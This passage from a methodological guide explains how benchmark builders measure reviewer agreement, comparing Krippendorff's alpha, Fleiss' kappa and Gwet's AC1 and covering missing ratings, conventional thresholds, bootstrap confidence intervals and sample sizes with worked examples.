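### How alpha relates to Fleiss' kappa

Reviewers casting accept-or-reject votes can disagree in only one way, so every difference function gives the same alpha. When no votes are missing, the only difference between alpha and Fleiss' kappa is that alpha multiplies chance disagreement by n/(n − 1).

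The factor comes from the way alpha draws random votes. In the ten-item example, with 20 accepts and 10 rejects, chance disagreement in Fleiss' kappa is 0.444. Alpha draws the second vote from the 29 that remain after the first, which gives 2 × 20 × 10 / (30 × 29) = 0.460. Substituting the factor into the formula gives

alpha = 1 − (1 − kappa) × (n − 1)/n

Kappa was 0.55 and n is 30, so alpha is 1 − 0.45 × 29/30 = 0.565.

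Krippendorff makes the correction because a rating cannot be compared with itself. Each pair used to calculate observed disagreement contains ratings from two different reviewers. If the chance estimate allows the same rating to be drawn twice, it includes some matches that could never occur in the data and overestimates chance agreement slightly.

Shuffling the example's 30 votes and assigning them to the ten items at random shows the effect. Over many shuffles, alpha averages exactly 0, as it should when votes are unrelated to items. Kappa averages −1/29, or about −0.03.

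Gwet gets the same value of alpha by multiplying observed agreement by 1 − 1/n and adding 1/n, while leaving chance agreement as it is in Fleiss' kappa. In the example, observed agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.807, and alpha is again (0.807 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.565.

Alpha exceeds kappa by (1 − kappa)/n, where n is the total number of ratings, so the gap shrinks as n grows and disappears when agreement is perfect. For MTBBench, where ten experts sorted 45 questions, n is 450 and the gap is about 0.0005, which is why kappa and alpha were both 0.79. The gap matters mostly in small trial rounds. If two reviewers vote on five items and kappa is 0, alpha is 0.10.

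The same formula links alpha for grades to a version of Fleiss' kappa that uses the same difference function, again provided that every item has the same number of ratings. In Krippendorff's example, the number of ratings varies between items. With squared differences, Gwet's package gives an alpha of 0.849 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.865 for this example, whereas alpha could never be lower than kappa with complete data. Alpha gives an item with four ratings twice the weight of an item with two, while Gwet's extended kappa weights them equally when calculating observed agreement.

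## Handling missing ratings

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but whether the result can be trusted depends on why they are missing.

### Why ratings are missing

Benchmark builders leave out many ratings on purpose. Liu and colleagues gave each of their 96 sampled office tasks to two members of a three-person panel, so a third of the possible ratings are missing. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, argue that studies of expert judgement have to allow such gaps. Their example is the Dutch child protection service, where an officer needs six to eight hours to assess one young offender, so no study could ask every officer to assess every case.

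Other blanks are unplanned. Reviewers drop out, skip items outside their field, or leave an item blank because they find the question unclear.

| Reason for the blank | What determines which ratings are missing | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planned partial overlap | The builder's assignment | None if the assignment is random |
| Reviewer drops out | How far the reviewer got | Small if each reviewer gets the items in a different random order |
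| Item outside the reviewer's field | The item's topic | Moderate: the coefficient describes agreement among specialists |
| Item too unclear to rate | The item's quality | High |

Reviewers who drop out cause trouble when everyone rates the items in the same order. The last items then get the fewest ratings, and if the builder sorted the list by topic or difficulty, those items are all of one kind. Blanks on items outside a reviewer's field are often acceptable, because a builder usually wants to know whether specialists agree. Blanks on unclear items are the most harmful, because reviewers would probably have disagreed on them.

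Statisticians call ratings "missing completely at random" when their absence is unrelated to the items and to the ratings the items would have received. Only random assignment guarantees this.

### What deleting incomplete items costs

The simplest way to handle missing ratings is to delete every item that has one. This would remove all 96 office tasks, because each lacks one reviewer's rating.

Krippendorff's example of four reviewers and 12 items has seven missing ratings, in items 1, 10, 11 and 12. Deleting those four items also discards their nine existing ratings.

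| | All pairable ratings | Eight complete items only |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used | 40 | 32 |
| Observed disagreement (nominal) | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Expected disagreement (nominal) | 0.779 | 0.720 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.743 | 0.653 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.815 | 0.685 |

The reviewers agreed perfectly on items 1, 10 and 11, so deleting them removes agreement but no disagreement. It also removes all the 5s and more than half of the 1s, which makes the remaining grades more alike and lowers expected disagreement.

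Deletion can also raise alpha. If reviewer D had skipped item 6, which received the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, deletion would remove the most disputed item as well, and nominal alpha would rise from 0.653 to 0.798. Alpha calculated from all the pairs would rise only from 0.743 to 0.768.

Software may delete items without the user noticing. Ten Hove and colleagues looked at 20 coefficients in irr, a widely used R package. Alpha uses every available pair of ratings, iota returns no value if any rating is missing, and the rest drop incomplete items. Fleiss' kappa is 0.64 on Krippendorff's data when incomplete items are dropped.

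Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated the effect of ratings missing completely at random. They generated ratings of 100 items with a known level of agreement, removed 10%, 25% or 50% of the ratings, and compared Fleiss' kappa after deletion with alpha. The table shows the percentage by which the average estimate differed from the true value.

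| Ratings removed | Kappa: five reviewers, low agreement | Kappa: five reviewers, high agreement | Kappa: ten reviewers, medium agreement | Alpha: largest error in the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 25% | −1.4 | +8.3 | −7.8 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −25.9 | −25.7 | −23.7 | −0.7 |

Alpha was almost unaffected even with half the ratings missing. Kappa failed because deleting incomplete items left so few. If each rating has a 50% chance of being missing, an item with five reviewers is complete only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so about three items out of 100 remain. With ten reviewers, fewer than one item in 100 would be complete, so the last figure in that column probably comes from the few simulated datasets in which any item remained. With 10% of ratings missing and five reviewers, about 59 items out of 100 remain and deletion does little harm.

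### Fleiss' kappa and AC2 with unequal numbers

Fleiss' kappa allows reviewers to change from item to item, but it is unsuitable when the number of ratings per item varies. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022), a paper on measuring agreement when annotators label different subsets, goes too far in calling it unsuitable for such data in general.

An extended version of Fleiss' kappa doesn't require every item to have the same number of ratings. For each item with at least two ratings, it calculates the share of rating pairs that match, then averages these shares across items. Gwet applied this version to Krippendorff's data, along with AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement is low when one category dominates.

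| Coefficient | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal alpha | 0.800 | 0.221 | 0.743 |
| Extended Fleiss' kappa | 0.818 | 0.239 | 0.761 |
| AC1 | 0.818 | 0.190 | 0.775 |

Observed agreement differs because, unlike alpha, the extended kappa and AC1 give every item equal weight. A builder could also divide all the matching pairs by all the possible pairs, as Moons and Vandervieren do for complete data. This gives 43/55, or 0.782, because an item with four ratings has six pairs and an item with two has only one. The three methods give the same observed agreement when every item has the same number of ratings. A paper with unequal numbers should therefore name the software or give the formula, as "Fleiss' kappa" could mean 0.64 or 0.761 for the same ratings.

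The coefficients also differ in how they treat item 12, which only one reviewer rated. Alpha drops it, but Gwet's AC1 and its graded version, AC2, use it to estimate how common each category is, and therefore chance agreement. The reported kappa of 0.761 also depends on item 12, but would be 0.762 without it.

Items with only one rating matter more when they make up most of the data. Bao and colleagues had 3,000 policy questions assessed, but only a random 600 were assessed a second time. Alpha would exclude the other 2,400. AC2 and the extended kappa would include them to estimate the category shares more precisely, which is an advantage because the 600 were chosen at random.

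Missing ratings become a problem if the builder sends only doubtful items for a second review. Suppose reviewers accept half of the doubtful items and agree on 70% of them, while the accept share in the whole pool is 90%. Kappa and AC1 are both 0.40 when calculated from the doubtful items alone. If chance agreement is calculated from the whole pool instead, kappa falls to −0.67 and AC1 rises to 0.63. These last two values are not meaningful because they combine observed agreement on the doubtful items with chance agreement for the whole pool. The builder should report the value for the doubtful items alone and say how they were selected.

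### Blanks that depend on the item

No coefficient in the table corrects for blanks that depend on an item's quality. The ten-item example from the section on Fleiss' kappa shows how much a few such blanks can distort a coefficient. In that example, three reviewers unanimously accepted five items, unanimously rejected two and split on three.

| Blanks | Ratings missing | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0.565 |
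| The outvoted reviewer skips each split item | 3 of 30 | 1 |
| Two of the three reviewers skip each clearly bad item | 4 of 30 | 0.138 |

In the second row, reviewers with doubts left the item blank instead of voting, which removed all the disagreement. Only 10% of the ratings are missing, and that proportion did no harm in the simulation by Zapf and colleagues, where the blanks were random. In the third row, reviewers skipped the form for obviously unusable items. Each of those items has one rating, so alpha excludes them, which removes the best evidence that the reviewers could recognise a bad item.

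The remaining ratings cannot show why others are missing. A benchmark builder can look for warning signs by counting the blanks on each item and checking whether items with blanks received lower grades from the reviewers who rated them. It is better to ask reviewers why they skipped an item, and better still to have another expert rate it.

If none of that is possible, the builder can calculate alpha twice, filling each blank once with the vote that matches the item's other ratings and once with the vote that conflicts with them. In the second row, this gives a range from 0.565 to 1, which is too wide to tell how well the reviewers agree. If the range is narrow, the blanks have little effect on alpha, whatever their cause.

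### Evasive answers

A reviewer who is unsure may choose a neutral option instead of leaving a blank, and the formula then counts the answer as a judgement. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) asked three physicians to choose the more realistic of two simulated patients' replies in each of 41 medical conversations, or to mark the two as "comparable". One physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, chose "comparable" 22 times, mostly for conditions outside that specialty.

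AC1 was 0.06 for all 41 cases and 0.48 for the 19 on which the specialist expressed a preference. Won and colleagues conclude that the low agreement came from the limits of the physicians' specialties, not from a real conflict over realism. Their percentages can be converted into the number of cases on which each pair of physicians gave the same answer.

| Pair | All 41 cases | 19 cases kept | 22 cases left out |
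|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist and second physician | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Specialist and third physician | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Second and third physicians | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The last row partly supports their explanation. The second and third physicians agreed on about 41% of the excluded cases and 42% of the cases kept, so the excluded cases were no harder for them, and the evasive answers reflect the specialist more than the cases.

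But the rise in AC1 is weak evidence of agreement. The specialist preferred the researchers' own simulator in 18 of the 19 remaining cases, which raised the specialist's preference rate from 43.9% to 94.7%. When one rater nearly always gives the same answer, the match rate depends mostly on how often the others give it too. The second physician chose the researchers' simulator in 14 of the 19 cases, so independent votes would have matched about 70% of the time, and the actual votes matched 68% of the time.

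Because of the prevalence effect, Won and colleagues do not report Fleiss' kappa for the 19 cases. Their other figures imply that it was between about −0.14 and −0.06, no higher than the −0.06 for all 41 cases.

Leaving out cases also changed the main result of the evaluation. The second physician's preference for the researchers' simulator rose from 58.5% to 73.7%, and the third's from 51.2% to 57.9%. Dropping every benchmark item that one reviewer declined to judge can likewise raise both agreement and the acceptance rate without any change to the original pool, because the remaining items are the ones people found easy to judge.

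A less drastic approach blanks only the evasive answers and keeps the other reviewers' ratings of the same items. For Won and colleagues, this would have kept 22 pairs of judgements by the second and third physicians. *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* takes this approach with assessors who could call a case "unassessable". It reports agreement both with those answers included and, using alpha, with them treated as missing. It also labels a case an extreme disagreement if one assessor calls it unassessable and another reaches a verdict.

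Reporting both values is good practice because they can differ widely. If the outvoted reviewers in the ten-item example had chosen "cannot judge" on the three split items, alpha would be 1 with those answers treated as missing and 0.63 with them treated as a third category.

A form could avoid much of this ambiguity by offering "outside my field" and "too unclear to judge" as separate options. "Outside my field" should count as missing because it describes the reviewer, not the item. An item that a qualified expert finds too unclear to judge is a poor candidate for a benchmark, so the builder can count that answer as a vote to reject if the written criteria say so before the review begins.

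### Strict and lenient reviewers in sparse designs

In a sparse design, each reviewer sees only a small part of the pool. L2-Bench, the language-teaching benchmark, is a large example. Edgell and colleagues drew a random sample of 504 tasks, 42 for each of 12 teaching skills, and aimed for an average of three ratings per task. They matched reviewers to skills using a survey of their experience, then assigned tasks at random within those skills.

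Of 367 invited practitioners, 241 completed the study. Edgell and colleagues excluded 20 who had worked implausibly fast or shown other signs of careless or dishonest rating. The remaining 221 gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks, about six or seven ratings per person.

With so few ratings per item, the results depend heavily on which reviewers see which items. In the earlier example of a constant one-point gap, a lenient reviewer graded four items 2, 3, 4 and 5, a strict one graded them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and interval alpha was 0.71. If two such lenient reviewers grade the first two items and two such strict reviewers grade the last two, the grades are 2, 3, 3 and 4, each given twice, and alpha is 1. The second and third items now look equally good, although every reviewer would have graded the third one higher. Random assignment produces a mixture of these cases that varies by chance.

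A mixed-effects model can separate strictness from quality. For this purpose, it would treat each grade as a sum:

grade = overall average + reviewer's leniency + item's quality + random error

The model estimates the variances of the leniency, quality and error terms. It can separate a reviewer's strictness from an item's low quality only if the reviewers' assignments overlap, which is another reason to rotate reviewers instead of splitting the items between separate pairs.

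The model that Edgell and colleagues used has a term for the reviewer but none for the item. For ratings of how authentic the tasks were, the variance was 0.158 between reviewers and 0.436 for everything else, so they attribute 27% of the variance to reviewer strictness. They take the remaining 73% as evidence that practitioners share an underlying sense of quality, but this does not follow, because the remainder combines real differences between tasks with random error and could be nearly all error. Adding an item term would have separated the two, which is what the builder most needs to know in a sparse design.

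Edgell and colleagues' figures show how unreliable a single task's score is. The variance in reviewer strictness was 0.158, which is a standard deviation of 0.40 grade points. When three reviewers' grades are averaged, strictness alone gives the average a standard deviation of 0.40/√3, or 0.23. The difference between the averages of two equally good tasks with different reviewers would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.32, before any other error. The average for all tasks was 4.42 on a five-point scale, so good tasks had little room to stand out. Edgell and colleagues conclude that averages for a whole teaching skill are more informative than results for single tasks.

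The model can also adjust grades for reviewers' leniency, which makes the averages of different items easier to compare. Agreement between the adjusted grades will usually be higher than alpha for the raw grades because differences in leniency no longer lower it. A builder should report it separately, not in place of alpha.

### Releasing items in batches

Only 60% of the 474 L2-Bench tasks reached the target of three ratings. Edgell and colleagues had 1,447 ratings, more than the 1,422 needed to give every task three, but some tasks received more than three while others received one or two.

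They recommend that future studies release items in batches, opening the next batch only when every item in the last one has enough ratings. If reviewers drop out, fewer items will have ratings, but nearly all of those will have enough for the builder to compute Fleiss' kappa as well as alpha. The builder should assign items to batches at random, rather than by topic or expected difficulty, so that the unrated items don't bias the result.

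If keen volunteers finish the first batch and leave later ones to other people, a difference between batches could come from the reviewers rather than the items. A mixed-effects model needs overlap between batches to separate the two effects, and a builder can create it by asking some early reviewers to return or by giving later reviewers a few items from the first batch. A batch can also stall while it waits for a rare specialist, so a builder with a diverse pool may want a separate queue for each field.

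## Judging whether the agreement is high enough

Benchmark builders usually judge whether a coefficient is high enough by looking it up on a published scale, but the same value often gets different ratings on the commonly used scales.

### The conventional scales

The best-known scale comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch wanted to describe the kappas consistently in one example, in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The two gave the same diagnosis to 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, for Cohen's kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example.

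Fleiss proposed another scale for kappa in 1981, and the statistician Douglas Altman proposed one in 1991. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook on agreement, sets out both. Krippendorff's thresholds, by contrast, are for alpha. Altman merged Landis and Koch's two lowest ranges and renamed the top two. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, prefers Altman's wording because Landis and Koch's "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, but he regards both scales as only a guide.

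| Scale | Coefficient | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, 1977 | Kappa | Below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, 0.81 to 1 almost perfect |
| Fleiss, 1981 | Kappa | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.75 intermediate to good, above 0.75 excellent |
| Altman, 1991 | Kappa | Up to 0.20 poor, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good, 0.81 to 1 very good |
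| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.667 unreliable, 0.667 to 0.800 tentative conclusions only, 0.800 and above reliable |

Kappa and alpha are nearly equal when no ratings are missing and the sample is not tiny, so people often apply any of these scales to either coefficient. The next table applies the scales to four values from earlier sections and one from Philipp and colleagues, who had ten physicians judge whether AI-written answers to 200 German medical questions were correct.

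| Value | Ratings | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | Altman | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Fleiss's psychiatric diagnoses | Moderate | Intermediate to good | Moderate | Unreliable |
| 0.612 | German medical answers | Substantial | Intermediate to good | Good | Unreliable |
| 0.694 | TerraBench audit | Substantial | Intermediate to good | Good | Tentative |
| 0.79 | MTBBench questions | Substantial | Excellent | Good | Tentative |
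| 0.856 | OmniVCBench candidates | Almost perfect | Excellent | Very good | Reliable |

Only the last value is rated favourably on every scale. Philipp and colleagues describe their 0.612 as moderate to substantial, but by Krippendorff's thresholds it is too low even for tentative conclusions. An author who chooses the scale after seeing the value can nearly always find one that rates it favourably.

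### Where the 0.8 rule came from

In computational linguistics, 0.8 became the minimum reliability required of labelled data. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the variables were coded with a reliability below 0.8. Random coding errors weaken the measured correlation, so an unreliable coding scheme can hide a real relationship.

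Linguists learned the rule largely from *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996), which urged the field to adopt kappa. Carletta reported that content analysts regarded values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. A footnote treated alpha and kappa as similar enough for the same thresholds to apply to both. Carletta also repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used, but later researchers mostly ignored it and kept the thresholds.

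Twelve years later, Carletta and Dennis Reidsma tested the rule on the field's main use of labelled data, training and testing classifiers. They generated 3,000 artificial examples, each with one feature and one true label, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples. They tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels, as researchers normally have to do, and once against the true ones. They varied the number of mistakes to cover kappa values from 0 to 1.

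Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas. Its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its correct predictions counted as errors in the corrupted test data.

The result was different when the simulated coder overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test data had the same bias, the measured accuracy was higher than the true accuracy. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this happened only at kappas below about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, it happened at kappas that the field considered tolerable, and when it was weak, it could happen even above 0.8. Replacing kappa with alpha made little difference.

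Disagreements between reviewers of benchmark items, like those between labellers of training data, can be scattered or patterned. Suppose two reviewers vote on 100 questions, 20 in each of five subjects. They both accept 60, both reject 25 and split on the other 15, so kappa is 0.66 however the splits are distributed across subjects. If three of the splits fall in each subject, dropping the disputed questions removes three questions from every subject. If all 15 are chemistry questions, dropping them leaves at most five chemistry questions in the benchmark.

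Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. This test is useless for accept-or-reject votes, because every disputed item has one accept and one reject, so one vote always determines the other. A benchmark builder can instead count the disputed items by subject, by question writer and by which reviewer voted to reject. Artstein also recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

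### Setting the minimum by what is at stake

Caban considers it a category error to judge AI systems that grade other systems' work by the Landis and Koch scale, which came from studies of human raters. Caban proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the consequences of a mistake:

| Use of the ratings | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
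| Scoring that decides deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting | 0.80 |

The first value is Krippendorff's, and Caban proposed the other two. Matching the minimum to the stakes is sensible, but the step from 0.67 to 0.70 is smaller than the margin of error in most reviews, so few reviews are precise enough to distinguish the first two tiers.

Caban wrote the tiers for scoring AI agents' work, but the same paper also applies the 0.80 minimum to a review of benchmark tasks. Pairs of annotators checked the tasks in WebArena Verified, a revised benchmark of web-browsing tasks, for problems such as ambiguity. Their kappa was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.85, so the whole interval meets the minimum.

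When agreement falls below the minimum, Caban recommends treating the failure as a sign that the criteria are too vague rather than lowering the minimum. In one of Caban's examples, three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203. A benchmark builder with a similar result would need to rewrite the criteria and repeat the review on new items.

Some ratings within a project matter less than others. The physicians' difficulty ratings in Philipp and colleagues' study, which had an alpha of 0.208, were used only to divide up the results and did not affect which answers counted as correct. The builder can reasonably set a lower minimum for a rating like this than for the vote that decides whether an item enters the benchmark.

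The minimum should also depend on the share of candidates that are good, because reviewers must be more accurate to reach the same kappa as one category becomes more dominant. Bland gives a formula for this relationship, assuming that each reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad items and that reviewers make mistakes independently. Solving it for the error rate shows how often each reviewer can be wrong before kappa drops below a given minimum.

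| Share of candidates that are good | Errors allowed, minimum of 0.667 | Errors allowed, minimum of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

A minimum of 0.80 is more than four times as strict when 95% of the items are good as when good and bad items are evenly mixed. A builder who expects few bad items and does not add any to the review should therefore set a lower minimum beforehand.

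Anyone setting a minimum for graded ratings also has to specify the difference function, because the same ratings can pass a minimum of 0.80 with one function and fail it with another, as in Krippendorff's 12-item example. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted coefficients for many tasks but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

### The margin of error

A different sample of items would have produced a different coefficient. A bootstrap estimates how different it might have been by treating the reviewed items as a stand-in for the whole pool:

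1. Draw as many items as the review contained, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each item brings all its ratings with it.
2. Recalculate the coefficient, including chance agreement.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

Kappa was 0.55 in the ten-item example from the section on Fleiss' kappa. One resample might contain items 1, 1, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 10, which gives 0.58. Another might contain items 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, which gives 0.25 because half of its items are split. About one resample in 1,000 will contain only unanimously accepted items, for which kappa is undefined. Such resamples are more common when reviewers accept nearly everything, and the builder should check how the software treats them.

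Resampling whole items is important. The program by Hayes and Krippendorff instead draws pairs of ratings and keeps expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested that procedure on simulated data with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time. Intervals from resampling whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both alpha and Fleiss' kappa. Intervals from the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa missed the true value far too often, even with 1,000 items. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) also recommends a bootstrap.

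Hayes and Krippendorff require the items to be independent of one another. Questions about the same figure are not independent, since a confusing figure can make reviewers disagree on all of them. If a pool contains such groups, the builder should resample by figure, keeping each figure's questions together. Otherwise the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

A bootstrap also estimates the probability that the true coefficient is below a chosen minimum, which is the share of resamples below it. For their 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff report an ordinal alpha of 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true alpha is below 0.80 is 95%, and the probability that it is below 0.70 is about 1%. They conclude that the data's reliability would be seriously in doubt if the minimum were 0.80 but acceptable if it were 0.70.

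The second conclusion relies on the confidence intervals that Zapf and colleagues found to be too narrow. Gwet used a formula for the variance of alpha to calculate a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.84 for the same articles. That result is for interval alpha, which is almost equal to ordinal alpha here. With Gwet's standard error of 0.042, the probability that the true alpha is below 0.70 is roughly 9%.

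Some papers report only that agreement is significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this significance test irrelevant, because researchers need to know whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable. Bland gives an example in which ten psychotherapy analysts classified 40 statements by whether the speaker was acting as an adult, a parent or a child. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, which is more than 19 standard errors above zero, but few people would rely on ratings with that much disagreement.

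### Whether the reviewers are a sample too

The bootstrap above keeps the reviewers fixed and estimates only how much agreement would vary with other items. Gwet explains that this is enough if the researcher is interested only in these particular reviewers. This is the case for a builder whose three experts will go on to review the rest of the pool. If the experts stand in for a larger population, the margin of error must also account for how much agreement would vary with other experts.

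Gwet estimates this extra uncertainty with a jackknife, which leaves out one reviewer at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes. Gwet then adds the variance from the reviewers to the variance from the items.

| Data | Alpha | 95% interval, items sampled | 95% interval, items and reviewers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's 12 items, nominal | 0.743 | 0.42 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 |
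| 40 newspaper articles, interval | 0.757 | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.63 to 0.89 |

Although 0.743 looks respectable on its own, its interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. If the reviewers are treated as a sample, the interval extends down to "fair".

For the newspaper articles, the standard error is 0.042 from the articles alone and 0.064 in total, so the part due to the five observers is about 0.048. Sampling more articles would reduce the error from the articles but do little for the error from the observers, which depends mainly on how many observers there are. A builder who wants to claim that any qualified expert would agree with the panel therefore needs more experts as well as more items.

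### Gwet's benchmarking method

Gwet argues in the handbook chapter that comparing a point estimate with a scale is misleading, because a value from a small study can be high by chance. With ten items, two reviewers and two categories, a coefficient of 0.50 counts as "moderate" but is not significantly different from zero. An earlier edition of the AgreeStat chapter describes a simulation in which reviewers rated items at random, and some coefficients were still high enough to be labeled "excellent".

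Gwet instead calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each range of a scale, then adds the probabilities from the top range down. The coefficient gets the label of the first range that brings the total above 95%. The next table applies this method to the alpha of 0.743, using Gwet's standard errors, a normal distribution and the fact that the true value cannot exceed 1.

| Landis and Koch range | Probability of this range or higher, items sampled | Probability, items and reviewers sampled |
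|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 32% | 32% |
| Substantial | 83% | 74% |
| Moderate | 99% | 96% |

Read directly, an alpha of 0.743 is "substantial", but Gwet's method rates it "moderate" because there is a 17% chance that the true alpha is below 0.60. With the reviewers included, the agreement only just qualifies as "moderate".

Gwet thinks the choice of scale matters less than this way of using it, but rejects Fleiss's scale because its middle range, 0.40 to 0.75, is too broad. A coefficient of 0.75 may be acceptable, but few people would accept 0.40.

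One objection is that the label now depends on the size of the study, so two panels that agree equally well can get different labels because one reviewed more items. Gwet accepts this, noting that agreement labelled "poor" may still be excellent and that the label means only that the data could not rule out poor agreement. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether the agreement was poor or the data were too limited, so the interval or the probabilities themselves are more useful to publish than the label.

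### How many items

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving the width takes four times as many items. The next table uses the same mix of votes as the ten-item example and changes only the number of items. It uses a variance formula of the same form as Gwet's, adapted to Fleiss' kappa.

| Items | Kappa | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
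| 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

Zapf and colleagues simulated 50, 100 and 200 items and found that the bootstrap interval's coverage improved with more items, coming close to 95% at 200. The interval was less accurate with three reviewers than with five or ten. They also analysed four pathologists' ratings of 50 breast cancer samples. On one yes-or-no measure the pathologists matched 96% of the time and Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, but the bootstrap interval ran from 0.65 to 1, so 50 items were not enough to rule out a value below Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.667.

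A builder can also use the minimum acceptable agreement to choose the sample size. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* (2024) used a published table to find that its design needed 59 scans to show with 90% power that kappa exceeded 0.50. The required number depends on how far above the minimum the true value is likely to be, which a trial round can suggest. If the true value is barely above the minimum, the required sample will be too large to be practical.

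### A verdict with the minimum fixed in advance

Suppose a builder wants to compare AI systems on a new benchmark, and nobody will use the scores to approve a system for deployment. Before the review begins, the builder writes down that three experts will vote on a random sample of 150 candidates and that the lower end of the 95% interval for Fleiss' kappa must be above 0.667. If it isn't, the builder will rewrite the criteria and have the experts review a fresh sample. Zapf and colleagues also use the lower limit, requiring it to exceed 0.6 before anyone calls agreement substantial.

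| Accept votes | Items |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 90 |
| 2 of 3 | 12 |
| 1 of 3 | 8 |
| 0 of 3 | 40 |

Observed agreement is 0.911 and the accept share is 0.671, so chance agreement is 0.559 and kappa is 0.799. The standard error is 0.042, which gives an interval from 0.72 to 0.88. The panel passes because the lower end is above 0.667.

If the builder had chosen 0.80 as the minimum, the panel's kappa of 0.799 would have failed, although it rounds to 0.80. The probability that the true kappa is below 0.80 is about one half. Without any minimum, the builder could have called the same result "excellent" using Fleiss's scale. The builder's paper should report the votes, the interval and the minimum, and say that the interval applies only to these three experts.

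### Why the scales do not fit AC1

AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.84 for the same 150 items. A benchmark builder whose kappa fell below a preset minimum of 0.80 could report AC1 instead and appear to have met the minimum.

In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), four pairs of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. The first three pairs had kappas of 0.565, 0.600 and 0.737, and AC1 values of 0.757, 0.840 and 0.820. On the Landis and Koch scale, all three get a higher label with AC1, and the second moves up two ranges, from "moderate" to "almost perfect". The label also depends on the coefficient in the video grounding benchmark by Otsubo and colleagues. Their AC1 of 0.782 for surgical videos is "substantial", but the kappa implied by their figures is about 0.23,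 which is "fair".

Nor can a builder fix this by choosing a somewhat higher minimum for AC1. Reviewers who vote at random always have an expected kappa of about 0, whatever share of items they accept. Their expected AC1 depends on that share:

| Share of items accepted at random | Expected AC1 | Landis and Koch label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Slight |
| 80% | 0.53 | Moderate |
| 90% | 0.78 | Substantial |
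| 95% | 0.90 | Almost perfect |

Gwet's benchmarking method adjusts for the margin of error but leaves the ranges unchanged, so it does not solve the problem either. The doctors who reviewed BanTMedQA's medical answers had a kappa of −0.011 but an AC1 of 0.894, and with 2,000 answers the margin of error is too small to change the AC1's label of "almost perfect".

*Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025), a study of growth lines in children's teeth, notes that nobody has yet established thresholds for AC1, and reports kappa alongside AC1. A benchmark builder should apply a threshold only to the coefficient it was set for.

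## Deciding which items to admit

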